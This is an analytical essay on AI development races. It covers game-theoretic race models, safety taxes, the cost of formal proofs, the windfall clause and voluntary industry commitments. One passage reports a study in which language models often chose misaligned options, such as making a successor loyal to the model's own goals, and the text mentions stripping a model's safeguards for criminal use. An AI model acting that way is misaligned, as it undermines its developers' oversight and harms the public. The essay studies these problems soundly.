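Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. All of them then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the cut raises its expected payoff by seε/µ. But the cut also makes its AI less likely to work in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so the team chooses s = µ/(en), again capped at 1.

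In a third version each team knows only its own capability. The strongest team still wins, and a team takes large risks only if it knows that it is weak. The paper's formulas give these disaster risks:

| Teams | µ | e | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
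| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Adding teams raises the risk in all of these examples, but it can lower the risk when capability matters much more than precautions and each team knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%, because the most capable of five teams is unlikely to be weak enough to skimp on precautions.

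The result on information counts against publishing rankings of who is ahead, but it may not hold in richer models. *Information in Risky Technology Races* found that public knowledge of capabilities seems to help, at least in the early and uncertain stages of development, and cautioned against relying too heavily on any one model, including its own. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied firms that can agree to go slowly and can respond if a rival speeds up. In their model, a firm whose internal progress stays hidden for longer can build a bigger lead before anyone reacts, so breaking the agreement is more attractive. Secrecy may therefore help in a one-off race, but it makes cooperation harder. Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably more relevant here, since universal use of a safe design would depend on cooperation that developers can check.

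### Adding a safe design to the model

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that developers always give up one unit of speed for each unit of safety, but a safe design might slow them down less. The extension that follows is not part of the original model.

Let safety cost speed at rate k, so that a team's score is c − ks. To overtake, the runner-up now has to choose a safety level below s − D/k, and it stays behind as long as (1 − e)s ≥ s − D/k. The leader's safety is therefore

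s = D/(ke), capped at 1.

With D = 0.2 and e = 1, the risk of disaster is 80% at k = 1, 60% at k = 0.5 and zero at k = 0.2. A safe design helps a developer in a race only to the extent that k is small relative to the developer's lead, D. If a rival narrows the gap and D falls to 0.1, the risk at k = 0.2 rises from zero to 50%.

Dividing every score by k has the same effect as making capability more important. This fits the original paper, in which Armstrong and colleagues found that risk always falls as capability becomes more important, since teams then gain little by skimping on safety. They thought people could do little to change how much capability matters, beyond favouring research paths on which risk-taking gains little. A safe design that took little extra work would create such a path.

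The extension also suggests measuring two quantities in months: D, the leader's head start, and k, the delay from using the safe design in full. If e = 1, a developer with a three-month lead and a six-month delay could sustain a safety level of 0.5. It would adopt the design in full only if the delay fell to three months or the lead grew to six. Estimates of both will be rough, but a shrinking lead or a growing delay would be an early sign that adoption is becoming less likely.

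Because k and e multiply, halving enmity helps as much as halving the cost of the design. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) extended the original model with a pledge that the winner will give away part of any enormous profits. If the winner gives away half, and every firm values the recipients' good as highly as its own victory, effective enmity halves. Increasing D may be harder. A government could subsidise the more careful developer, but *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) found that such subsidies don't reliably improve safety when that developer is only slightly more careful than its competitors.

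However, a provably safe design may be all-or-nothing. Suppose each developer either uses it in full or builds an unsafe system that works with probability u. If using the safe design delays the leader by more than its lead, the runner-up can overtake by building the unsafe system. Overtaking is worth u to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth 1 − e. With e = 0.5, the runner-up overtakes if it believes the unsafe system is more than 50% likely to work. The leader, expecting this, would skip the safe design too, because it would rather win with an unsafe system than lose to one. Optimism about unsafe systems is therefore dangerous even in developers who don't much mind losing.

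### Three labs and a shared danger

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled how fast labs go through a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides what share of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a lab that goes faster reaches each dangerous stage knowing less about how to handle it.

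In the main example, three racing labs spend 50% of their compute on this research and get through the period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for every lab, they take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 6%. The rule is chosen to maximise the labs' combined payoff, without counting harm to the public, so even labs that cared only about themselves would be better off going much more slowly if each could be sure the others would too.

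Developers skip safety partly because they are competing for commercial leadership. In the example, a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other wins 55% of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three are level. A rule that applies to every lab makes them all finish at the same time, so none gains from speed.

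The other part is the shared hazard. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the prospects of all three, but a lab choosing its speed counts only its own loss. Gan combines the two forces in a hurdle, which is the smallest reduction in cumulative hazard for which a lab will accept another month's delay. Under the common rule the hurdle is r, the monthly cost of waiting, which Gan sets at 0.25%. For a racing lab it is

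Nr + κ(N − 1)π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25%.

Here N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total potential gain. The racing hurdle is 33 times as high as the one under the common rule, mostly because of the contest. But the contest and labs' failure to count all the harm from their research reinforce each other. With both present, labs spend 50% of their compute on capability research. They would spend 0.33% without the contest, and 3.1% if the contest remained but each lab counted all the harm from its own research.

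One lab's restraint reduces the risk of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three cuts its research to the level the rule would set, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction from a common rule. The other two labs are still dangerous and still competing with each other. Most of the benefit comes from the restrained lab's own hazard almost disappearing. If its rivals hadn't slowed down at all, the risk would have been about 61%. The White House accord, which sets no limit on speed, doesn't slow the race in the model.

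Full openness slows the labs as much as a common rule does. If every lab published its capability findings at once, all of them would work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. Each lab's research would also make every lab's position more dangerous, so each would take into account all the risk it added. In the earlier model, two teams of equal capability (D = 0) take no precautions at all, because a team can still get ahead by skimping on safety, whereas under full openness in Gan's model its rivals would receive any advance immediately.

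Openness would help much less in practice than in the model. Gan notes that a delay before publication restores some of the competition, that labs could keep some research private, and that foreign rivals would read whatever the labs published. The model also includes only the competing labs. Publishing capability findings would help criminals and hobbyists too, and neither group would have any reason to slow down.

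Several of the most striking numbers are assumptions. The 18 months and the 75% are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing labs would spend half their compute on capability research, then chose the strength of the contest to produce that behaviour, so the model isn't evidence that labs really race that fast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule reduces it to 3.8%, and the contest explains less of the difference. If the chance is below about 12%, no contest is strong enough to make labs spend half their compute on capability research. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%, although those don't assume development at full speed.

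The common rule would also nearly halt capability research, leaving it 0.06% of compute. If a rule could delay the end of the takeoff period by at most 12 months, the best one would reduce the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 47%. The model supports the direction of its results fairly well: competing labs go faster than they would if they chose their pace together, and restraint works much better when it binds all of them. In Gan's main calculations, the risk also rises with the number of labs, from 53% for two to 81% for four.

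### When developers spend the safety gain

Making safety easier to achieve may not reduce risk as much as the formula D/(ke) suggests. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a puzzle very similar to the adoption problem, in which researchers discover how to align many AI systems with little loss of performance and tell every company and government. Years later, the systems companies deploy are as risky as before.

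In a 2022 model by Robert Trager, Paolo Bova and colleagues, a company trades safety against performance. A safety breakthrough lets it lower risk at the same performance or raise performance at the same risk, and competition pushes it towards the second. This is risk compensation, in which people take more risks because an activity has become safer. Seat belts and bicycle helmets usually keep most of their benefit despite this effect, but competition between companies can eliminate the benefit of a safety breakthrough entirely. Total risk can also rise in the model, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers highly unlikely to hold in practice.

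Risk compensation stops when companies reach a performance boundary, beyond which improving performance is prohibitively expensive. A company at the boundary can't turn extra safety into more performance, so better safety technology reduces its risk. Companies that care little about safety are likely to be at the boundary already. A small safety improvement may therefore do more good in a reckless industry than in a fairly careful one, where it might only encourage companies to pursue more performance.

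Gan found a partial loss of this kind. When safety research became 25% more productive, the risk would have fallen from 75% to 63% if labs had kept their original speed. But racing labs raised their research share from 50% to 61%, so the risk fell only to 66%. Across all the productivity improvements Gan tried, from 25% to 100%, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the potential reduction in risk.

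Developers can still trade away safety when a design has a mathematical proof, because the proof supports less confidence the more steps it covers. Its world model could be wrong at any step. Suppose better modelling halves the error rate per step from 0.001 to 0.0005, and the developer responds by letting the system run for 2,000 steps instead of 1,000. The confidence is about 37% both before and after, so the public is no safer. To catch this, somebody would have to record whether developers use a safe design, how they use it, and for how long.

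### When skipping precautions does harm

Speed also has benefits, so skipping precautions might be worth it in some races. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) looked for the conditions under which unsafe development harms the group in *To regulate or not*. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy whoever is doing better. In their model of the race, an unsafe developer works v times as fast as a safe one but, with probability p, suffers a setback and loses everything it has gained.

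Take a race with a large prize that is close at hand, so that earnings along the way hardly matter. Two safe developers share the prize. Two unsafe developers share it v times as quickly, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. The pair does better by being safe if

1 > v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/v.

What players copy is another matter. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half of it against an unsafe one, which makes three half-shares over the two encounters. A safe developer wins one half-share, against a safe rival, and nothing against an unsafe one. Safe behaviour therefore tends to spread only if

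1 > 3v(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3v).

If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and the developers are better off for it. Above 78%, safe development spreads on its own. Between the two, everyone would do better if everyone were safe, but unsafe development spreads anyway. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone and argue that rules requiring safety help only there. With more than two developers, the zone extends upwards until no level of risk makes safe development spread, because a larger group is more likely to include one that skips precautions and wins.

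If the prize is far off, steady earnings matter more and safe behaviour usually spreads by itself. In that case, Han and colleagues find that for some range of low risks, governments should encourage developers to take more risk.

These calculations count only the developers' gains and losses, so they probably underestimate the need for rules on powerful AI. Suppose that a setback also costs outsiders h times the value of the prize. Unsafe development then does more harm than good when

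p > (1 − 1/v)/(1 + h).

With v = 1.5 and h = 10, this threshold falls from 33% to 3%. The other threshold stays at 78%, because developers who ignore outsiders keep copying whatever benefits developers most. The dilemma zone then covers almost every plausible level of risk. A catastrophe that affected everyone would have an h far above 10.

Real industries are less uniform than this model. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulated the same race on networks in which a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common, and the results suggested that influencing a well-connected minority could change the behaviour of the rest. That would support trying to persuade a few leading companies first, although the simulations had at least 100 players, far more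 than the number of frontier developers.

### What people did in a race for money

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a version of this race on people. They recruited 471 participants online and paired them up, each playing a company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more in each round. A player who chose Unsafe against a Safe rival earned 2.4 units and the rival earned 0.6, while each player earned 2 if both chose Unsafe and 1 if both chose Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

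A winner who had played Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk grew with the share of rounds in which they had played Unsafe, up to a maximum that depended on their group. The two main preregistered predictions were that people would be safer with a maximum risk of 90% than with one of 60%, and that their attitudes to risk, measured by a choice of gambles, would predict how they played.

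Neither prediction held up. From the second round on, the 338 people in the main regressions chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. Their choice of gamble didn't predict their behaviour either. A third group, which the researchers added later with a maximum risk of only 10%, chose Unsafe 64% of the time. So people did respond to danger, but they hardly distinguished between a large risk and a very large one.

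In one regression, the odds that someone would choose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if their rival had just done so. People who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that competition and the fear of falling behind drive unsafe choices more than a taste for risk does.

The evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. These analyses were exploratory, and a search through data after a failed prediction can turn up patterns by chance. The effect of being behind, which applied after both players had chosen Safe, was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest regressions. The link with a rival's last move narrowly missed significance in the regression the researchers had planned in advance. Everyone in the experiment had a rival, so it can't show how people would have behaved without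 one. A setback also hurt only the person who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt people who had been careful too.

Still, the finding about rivals matches what companies say when they make a pause depend on what their competitors do. Researchers could test it on real developers by recording whether a company weakens its precautions soon after a competitor does. Language models would be poor stand-ins for people in further experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier models playing the same game adopt more extreme strategies than humans do.

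### Is it really a race?

All of these models depend on two disputable assumptions: that being first is very valuable, and that developers can't simply agree to be careful.

Developers have a shared interest in survival. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with D = 0.2 and e = 0.5, racing is worth 0.4 to the leader and 0.2 to the runner-up. If both agreed to be completely safe, the leader would get 1 and the runner-up 0.5. Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from a profit-sharing deal when the competition is most dangerous. In the two-firm model of Fudenberg and Koh, as Gan summarises it, firms race perpetually if the risk of disaster is low, but not if it is high. Developers who understood the danger might therefore stop racing voluntarily.

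But developers who want an agreement may still have reason to break it. If the leader in the example chose complete safety, the runner-up could win with a safety level just under 0.8, which would be worth nearly 0.8 to it, compared with 0.5 for keeping the agreement. A shared interest in survival can lead developers to negotiate, but somebody still has to check that they do what they agreed. That interest also has no effect on a developer who thinks the danger is imaginary.

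Reputation is another reason to doubt that developers will cut corners, since customers may abandon a company they catch doing it. Han and colleagues modeled this by giving unsafe developers a chance of being caught and losing that round's earnings. The threat was a strong deterrent in long races but made little difference in short ones, because the final prize was worth so much more than the lost earnings. In short races, the threat remained weak even if customers never came back. The argument from reputation is therefore good for ordinary AI products but weakest for a developer who expects a decisive advantage within a year or two.

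That advantage may not exist. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage would soon erase any country's lead, and the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against a superintelligent attacker. If they are right, coming second is much less harmful than politicians claim, but the belief that winning matters is enough to cause a race.

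Talk of a race may help to create that belief. If a government persuades a rival that losing would be as bad as a catastrophe, when the rival had thought it half as bad, e rises from 0.5 to 1. In a model with D = 0.2, this raises the risk of disaster from 60% to 80%, even if the technology stays the same. For this reason, Rendall and colleagues urge the United States to avoid provoking a race with China. Bova and colleagues also worry about the language of a race, and mostly write of "competition" instead.

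Fernández Domingos and Han told participants in their experiment that they were competing for "technological supremacy", which may have encouraged some of them to play Unsafe. Running the same game with the same payoffs but a neutral description would show how much of the participants' behaviour came from the incentives rather than the wording.

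## Making the safe design cheap enough to choose

Developers in a race skip safety when it would slow them down too much, so a safe design that slows them less should win more of them over. The safety tax is everything a developer gives up by choosing the safe design over the most capable alternative. The idea is best known from AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's talk *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), which used the name "alignment tax" for what developers lose by insisting on AI that tries to do what people want. Christiano saw two ways to deal with it. Developers can accept the tax, perhaps because someone has persuaded them or they have agreed to do so together. Or researchers can reduce it, by advancing algorithms that are easy to align or by making existing algorithms easier to align.

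If the tax were zero, nobody would have a reason to deploy the unsafe alternative. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) give the example of a proposal near the opposite extreme, to build nothing more capable than the AI of 2010. Such systems couldn't cause a catastrophe, but the proposal would fail because too many people would gain by building better ones. Dung and Mai warn that a provably safe system could go unused for the same reason.

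### What the tax includes

A safe system may perform worse than its rivals, come out later, or need extra compute (the chips and calculations used to train and run AI). Engineers have to build it, and someone has to prove that it is safe. It may also rule out uses that customers would pay for.

Some of these disadvantages affect the developer while it builds the system, and others affect customers each time they use it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes implementation competitiveness, which is whether a method avoids being much harder to carry out than the alternatives, from performance competitiveness, which is whether the finished system can keep up with its rivals. The paper proposes using a language model only to predict what people would write, and never what another AI would write. This might pass the first test but fail the second.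 Hubinger and colleagues hoped it would be fairly easy to implement, because developers already train models to predict text. But the system could do only what some group of very capable people could do, so it would fall further behind as other developers' AI surpassed people.

Suppose a safe design adds $200 million to the cost of building a model and lowers the price customers will pay for it by 4%. A developer with $10 billion in annual sales would lose $400 million a year from the lower price. A government grant could cover the $200 million, but the product would still be worse, and customers might go elsewhere.

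### How to measure it

Researchers usually measure only lost performance. *SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes a way of training reasoning models to be safe, defines the tax as

tax = max(0, J₀ − J),

where J₀ is the model's score on reasoning tests before safety training and J is its score afterwards. This is clear and easy to calculate, but it leaves out delay, compute and forbidden uses. It also counts any improvement as zero, so it can't show that a safety method has made a model more useful.

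A fuller measurement would compare two systems with the same architecture, data and total budget, using the safety method on only one. If the safety method takes up 10% of one budget, that share of the other budget should go to more ordinary training. Researchers should train each version several times, since scores vary by chance, and test it on work that customers pay for, counting refused requests as failures.

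They can then convert the result into months of delay. If the best models gain 2 points a month on a test, a safe system that scores 4 points lower is two months behind, and if it also takes a month longer to build, the total delay is three months. A developer can compare that delay with its lead over its nearest rival. If the estimate varies widely between tests, or keeps rising as researchers repeat the experiment on larger models, it is a poor guide to the delay the design would cause at the frontier.

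### What safety training has cost so far

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) came close to this procedure. It tested whether language models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI behaving badly. The researchers trained matched models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (short pieces of text). For one model, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes decision and does the right thing.

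Each model then faced thousands of scenarios with two options, such as whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents. In scenarios the documents had not covered, the rates were 40% and 6%. The gap remained after both models received the same further training as chat assistants. When the models were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the rates were 34% and 9%.

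The table shows the models' percentage scores on ordinary tests after that further training. For the models in the last column, the researchers added the documents only in a short extra stage at the end of the main training.

| Test | No added documents | Added throughout | Added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 53 | 51 | 47 |
| Easy science questions (ARC Easy) | 85 | 74 | 83 |
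| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 35 | 30 | 36 |
| Physical common sense (PIQA) | 66 | 55 | 63 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Letters within words (CUTE) | 33 | 31 | 32 |
| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 |

Tice and colleagues concluded that an average loss of 2 to 4 points is no obvious reason to reject the method. That is fair for a first attempt, although scores fell by 11 points on two tests and 6 on another. They could run each version only once, so some of the differences may be chance.

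The late version added only 1 billion tokens to the 550 billion, or about 0.2%. A full run took around 20,000 hours on an H100, a specialised AI chip, so the extra stage would have taken about 36 hours if training time is proportional to the number of tokens. After chat training, the late version chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, nearly as low as the 13.2% for the version with documents throughout. However, these were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and nobody yet knows how the extra compute or the benefit would change for frontier models.

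Safety training has reduced performance much more in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. *Safety Tax* (2025) studied what happens when developers train a model to reason, which weakens its safeguards, and then train it on examples of safe behaviour to restore them. When the examples were direct refusals, two models, DeepSeek-32B and LIMO, became safer, but their accuracy on reasoning tests fell by 15.2 and 14.6 points. A gentler set of examples reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less.

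Much of that loss may come from badly matched training data. Another model or a person usually writes the examples, in a style unlike that of the model in training. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting the examples in the model's own style. Compared with ordinary safety training, this raised average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% on one set of examples and 21.2% on another, without making the models less safe. The further the examples were from a model's own style, the more reasoning ability it lost. Because the gains are relative to ordinary safety training, they don't show that the loss is gone. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reviewed earlier remedies and found that a slight loss remained.

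All of these methods modify the standard way of training a neural network, and none comes with a proof. Dung and Mai point out that most designs that aim for a guarantee either avoid neural networks or differ greatly from the standard approach. A provably safe design would therefore probably lose more than 2 to 4 points, at least at first.

### When safer is also more useful

The tax can be negative if a safety technique also makes a model more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers and training favours the kind of answer they prefer. Researchers developed RLHF partly for safety, but it also makes models much easier to use, because a model fresh from its initial training is erratic and bad at following instructions. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of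 GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Developers adopted RLHF without any law requiring it, and according to Dung and Mai it is now a default ingredient in many language models.

A safe design could spread in the same way if it also made a product more reliable. A bank or hospital, for example, might pay extra for a system with a proven limit on its errors. But customers pay for the kinds of safety they notice, such as whether a model follows instructions. They see no benefit from a guarantee that it won't seize power in a situation they never encounter. A developer could therefore copy the parts of a safe design that customers will pay for and leave out the rest.

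### The falling cost of proof

Until recently, proving a design safe might have been the largest part of its extra cost. Verifying the seL4 microkernel took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The kernel has fewer than 10,000 lines of C, which works out to fewer than 500 lines verified per person-year. At that rate, verifying a million-line program would take more than 2,000 person-years.

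AI is well suited to writing proofs because its mistakes do little harm. As Kleppmann (2025) explains in *Prediction*, a small, trustworthy program checks each proof, rejects invalid ones and makes the AI try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, working largely on its own. Mathematicians had been working towards one for years.

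In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries in a few weeks, in a project with a company called Theorem. The proofs run to 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). No person could read that much, so anyone who relies on the proofs is relying on the checker and on the statement of what Claude proved.

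That statement is narrow. The libraries come with small programs for fuzz testing, or feeding software huge numbers of odd inputs to see whether it crashes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 of these programs that no input under 64 megabytes would cause a crash, a memory error or a failed built-in check. The proofs assume that the program runs as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory, on mathematical models of Linux and of a type of chip called RISC-V. Claude also fixed some bugs, and some of the targets it attempted remain unproved.

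A library could pass all this and still give wrong answers, as long as it didn't crash. The seL4 proof covers much more, because it shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. Comparing 20 person-years with a few weeks therefore exaggerates how much less work a proof now takes, though the reduction is clearly large. The restriction to RISC-V may not last. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete Linux program on x86, a far more widely used type of chip that is harder to model.

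None of this comes close to guaranteeing how a trained model will behave. Engineers might prove that the software running a model never crashes, but the model could still give instructions for making a nerve agent. A proof about the model's behavior would also need the safety specification and world model that Guaranteed Safe AI depends on. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs get easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to work such as writing the specification and choosing the assumptions.

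Suppose that producing proofs makes up 80% of the cost of verifying a design, and that specifying and modelling make up the other 20%. If proofs become a hundred times cheaper, the total falls to

0.8/100 + 0.2 = 0.208,

so the whole job is only about five times cheaper. Further progress on proofs could save at most another 0.8% of the original cost. The shares are invented, but money for reducing the safety tax should probably now go to specifications and world models before it goes to faster provers.

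### Helping developers pay

A free safe design could still go unused. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* identifies missing tools and high cost as barriers to verified software, but finds that organisations sometimes don't adopt verified code even when it already exists. It recommends starting with small, widely used programs, making a concrete plan for getting each one adopted, and building verification into the tools programmers already use.

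Tice and colleagues give similar advice to people who design safety methods for AI. Their method adds documents to the training data and needs no new algorithm, and they published their models, documents and tests. They relied on open-source training software and compute from a supercomputing centre in Bristol. A public body could similarly support a safe design by paying for shared specifications, proof tools and test systems that no single company would want to fund for its rivals.

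Subsidised compute would cover more of the cost of building a safe system, but a developer could use it to increase capability instead. A funder could restrict the grant to safety training and proofs, and release each instalment only after outsiders confirm that the system in use follows the safe design. If developers abandon the design when the grants stop, the subsidy has covered the extra cost of safety without reducing it.

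Governments can also encourage companies to adopt the safe design by buying only from those that do. If the design costs a company $300 million a year and the company keeps 30% of its government sales as profit, it would need at least $1 billion a year in extra government sales to break even. The condition should cover everything the company deploys, or the company could sell a safe system to the government and an unsafe one to everybody else. Government purchasing can also discourage safety, as it did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

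### The windfall clause

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause, a pledge to share extreme profits, mainly to spread the wealth from very powerful AI more fairly. Bova and colleagues added this pledge to the race model. The pledge makes finishing first matter less, because the winner keeps less and the losers benefit from what it gives away.

Let τ be the share the winner gives away. Let d measure how firms feel about the recipients, from 0 if a donation is as good as winning the money themselves to 1 if it is as bad as a disaster. If no disaster happens, winning is worth 1 − τd, and losing is worth (1 − τ)(1 − e) + τ(1 − d), where e is enmity towards rivals. The difference is (1 − τ)e. Dividing it by the value of winning gives the enmity that firms act on:

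e′ = e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Without a clause, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5 gave a 60% risk of disaster. If the firms pledge half of the prize and the lead stays the same, the effective enmity falls to about 0.28. The leader's safety level then rises to 0.72, and the risk falls to 28%. Both firms gain by signing, since the leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.65 and the runner-up's from 0.2 to 0.47. A pledge of about 65% would eliminate the risk.

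The clause would help even if a developer had to adopt the safe design in full or not at all. With half of the prize pledged, this runner-up would overtake a safe leader only if it was more than 72% confident that an unsafe system would work, up from 50% without the clause. But a runner-up certain that the unsafe system would work would overtake unless the winner had to give away the whole prize.

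Getting firms to sign may be difficult, because those that refuse still benefit from a safer race. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed. No firm could then gain by staying out while others sign, but a single refusal would block the whole agreement. A firm might also sign readily because it thinks extreme profits are unlikely, and its signature would then be weak evidence that it would pay.

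Bova and colleagues find that firms would rarely want to abandon the clause after learning who was ahead, though the leader would want to weaken it. After the race, the winner has a strong incentive to keep the money. It might also be powerful enough to disrupt any legal proceedings against it. If its rivals expect this, the clause won't make them more careful.

The choice of recipients also matters, because the clause has no effect if firms think donations are as bad as a disaster (d = 1, so e′ = e). The model also assumes that the winner can divide the prize. A company can share its profits, but a state that wants military dominance can't give half of it away and remain dominant.

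### People who want what the design forbids

Subsidies, contracts and profit-sharing can win over a developer who would accept a safe system at the right price, but not an extortionist who wants AI to break into hospitals' computers. A system that refuses to do that is worthless to the extortionist even if it is free. If the attack would bring in $5 million and removing another model's safeguards costs $300, saving money on engineering would not change the extortionist's decision.

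States that want weapons or surveillance the design forbids are in a similar position. Other governments could offer them more than the forbidden use is worth, which might work on a state with a lot to gain from trade. Paying criminals to use a safe design would give other people a reason to threaten the same crime.

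## Getting developers to commit voluntarily

A developer willing to accept the drawbacks of the safe design may still hesitate to do so unless it expects its rivals to accept them too, and they might be waiting for the same assurance. A social norm can sometimes provide that assurance without a law. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, in *The Grammar of Society* (2006), defines a social norm roughly as a rule that people prefer to follow if enough others follow it and expect them to do the same.

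Such a rule depends on what people believe about each other. It is more likely to last if they can see each other's conduct and if breaking the rule is costly. Suppose the safe design costs a company c = $300 million a year. If the company secretly drops it, outsiders find out with probability d. The company then loses customers, staff and goodwill worth L = $2 billion, as long as everyone else is following the rule. Blame usually weakens as breaches become common, so let the loss shrink in proportion to x, the share of other developers who comply. The company does better by complying if

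d × L × x > c, or x > c/(dL).

The figures in this example are invented. If outsiders catch half of all breaches, a company will comply only if it expects more than 30% of the others to comply. Universal compliance and universal neglect are therefore both stable, and a public pledge can help an industry move from neglect to compliance by changing what companies expect. If outsiders catch only a fifth of breaches, the threshold rises to 75%. Below a detection rate of 15%, a company gains by breaking the rule even if everyone else keeps it, which is why a pledge that nobody can check is fragile.

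### Two norms in biology

In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The experiments included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses. No one is known to have broken the moratorium. It lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions a condition of its grants.

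A later norm failed to prevent the birth of gene-edited babies. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit declared that it would be irresponsible to create such babies until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was broad social agreement. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, but none had made them public. A Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison.

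Scientists followed the 1974 request without any threat of prison, so the severity of the punishment does not explain the difference. Few laboratories could do the recombinant DNA experiments then, and the inventors of the technique had signed the request. The request was narrow enough that scientists could tell which experiments to postpone, and it delayed them by only a few months. They depended on publications and public grants, and could hardly get credit for a forbidden experiment without revealing it. By 2018 gene editing was cheap and many laboratories could do it. No institution was responsible for deciding when there was broad social agreement, and He Jiankui could work in secret until the babies were born. He also seems to have expected acclaim for being first.

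Only a few organisations can do frontier AI research, as was true of recombinant DNA research when scientists agreed to restrict it at Asilomar in 1975. But AI companies keep much of their research secret and expect to gain a great deal by being first. The scientists at Asilomar also had no shareholders to answer to, and the first big genetic engineering companies came later.

### Four tests for a commitment

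The two cases suggest four tests for any voluntary commitment: who it covers, what exactly it promises, whether outsiders can see a breach, and what violators lose. The table applies these tests to the main commitments by AI companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, in which a developer lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards it will use if a model acquires them.

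| Commitment | Who it covers | What it promises | Whether outsiders can see a breach | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 companies, mostly American | Eight pledges, including outside testing and protection for unreleased models; many are vague | Partly; only one pledge requires public reporting | Bad publicity |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 20 companies, including some from China, France and South Korea | To publish a framework, and not to develop or deploy a model whose severe risks exceed the company's own limits | Easily if a framework is missing; rarely if a company ignores it | Bad publicity |
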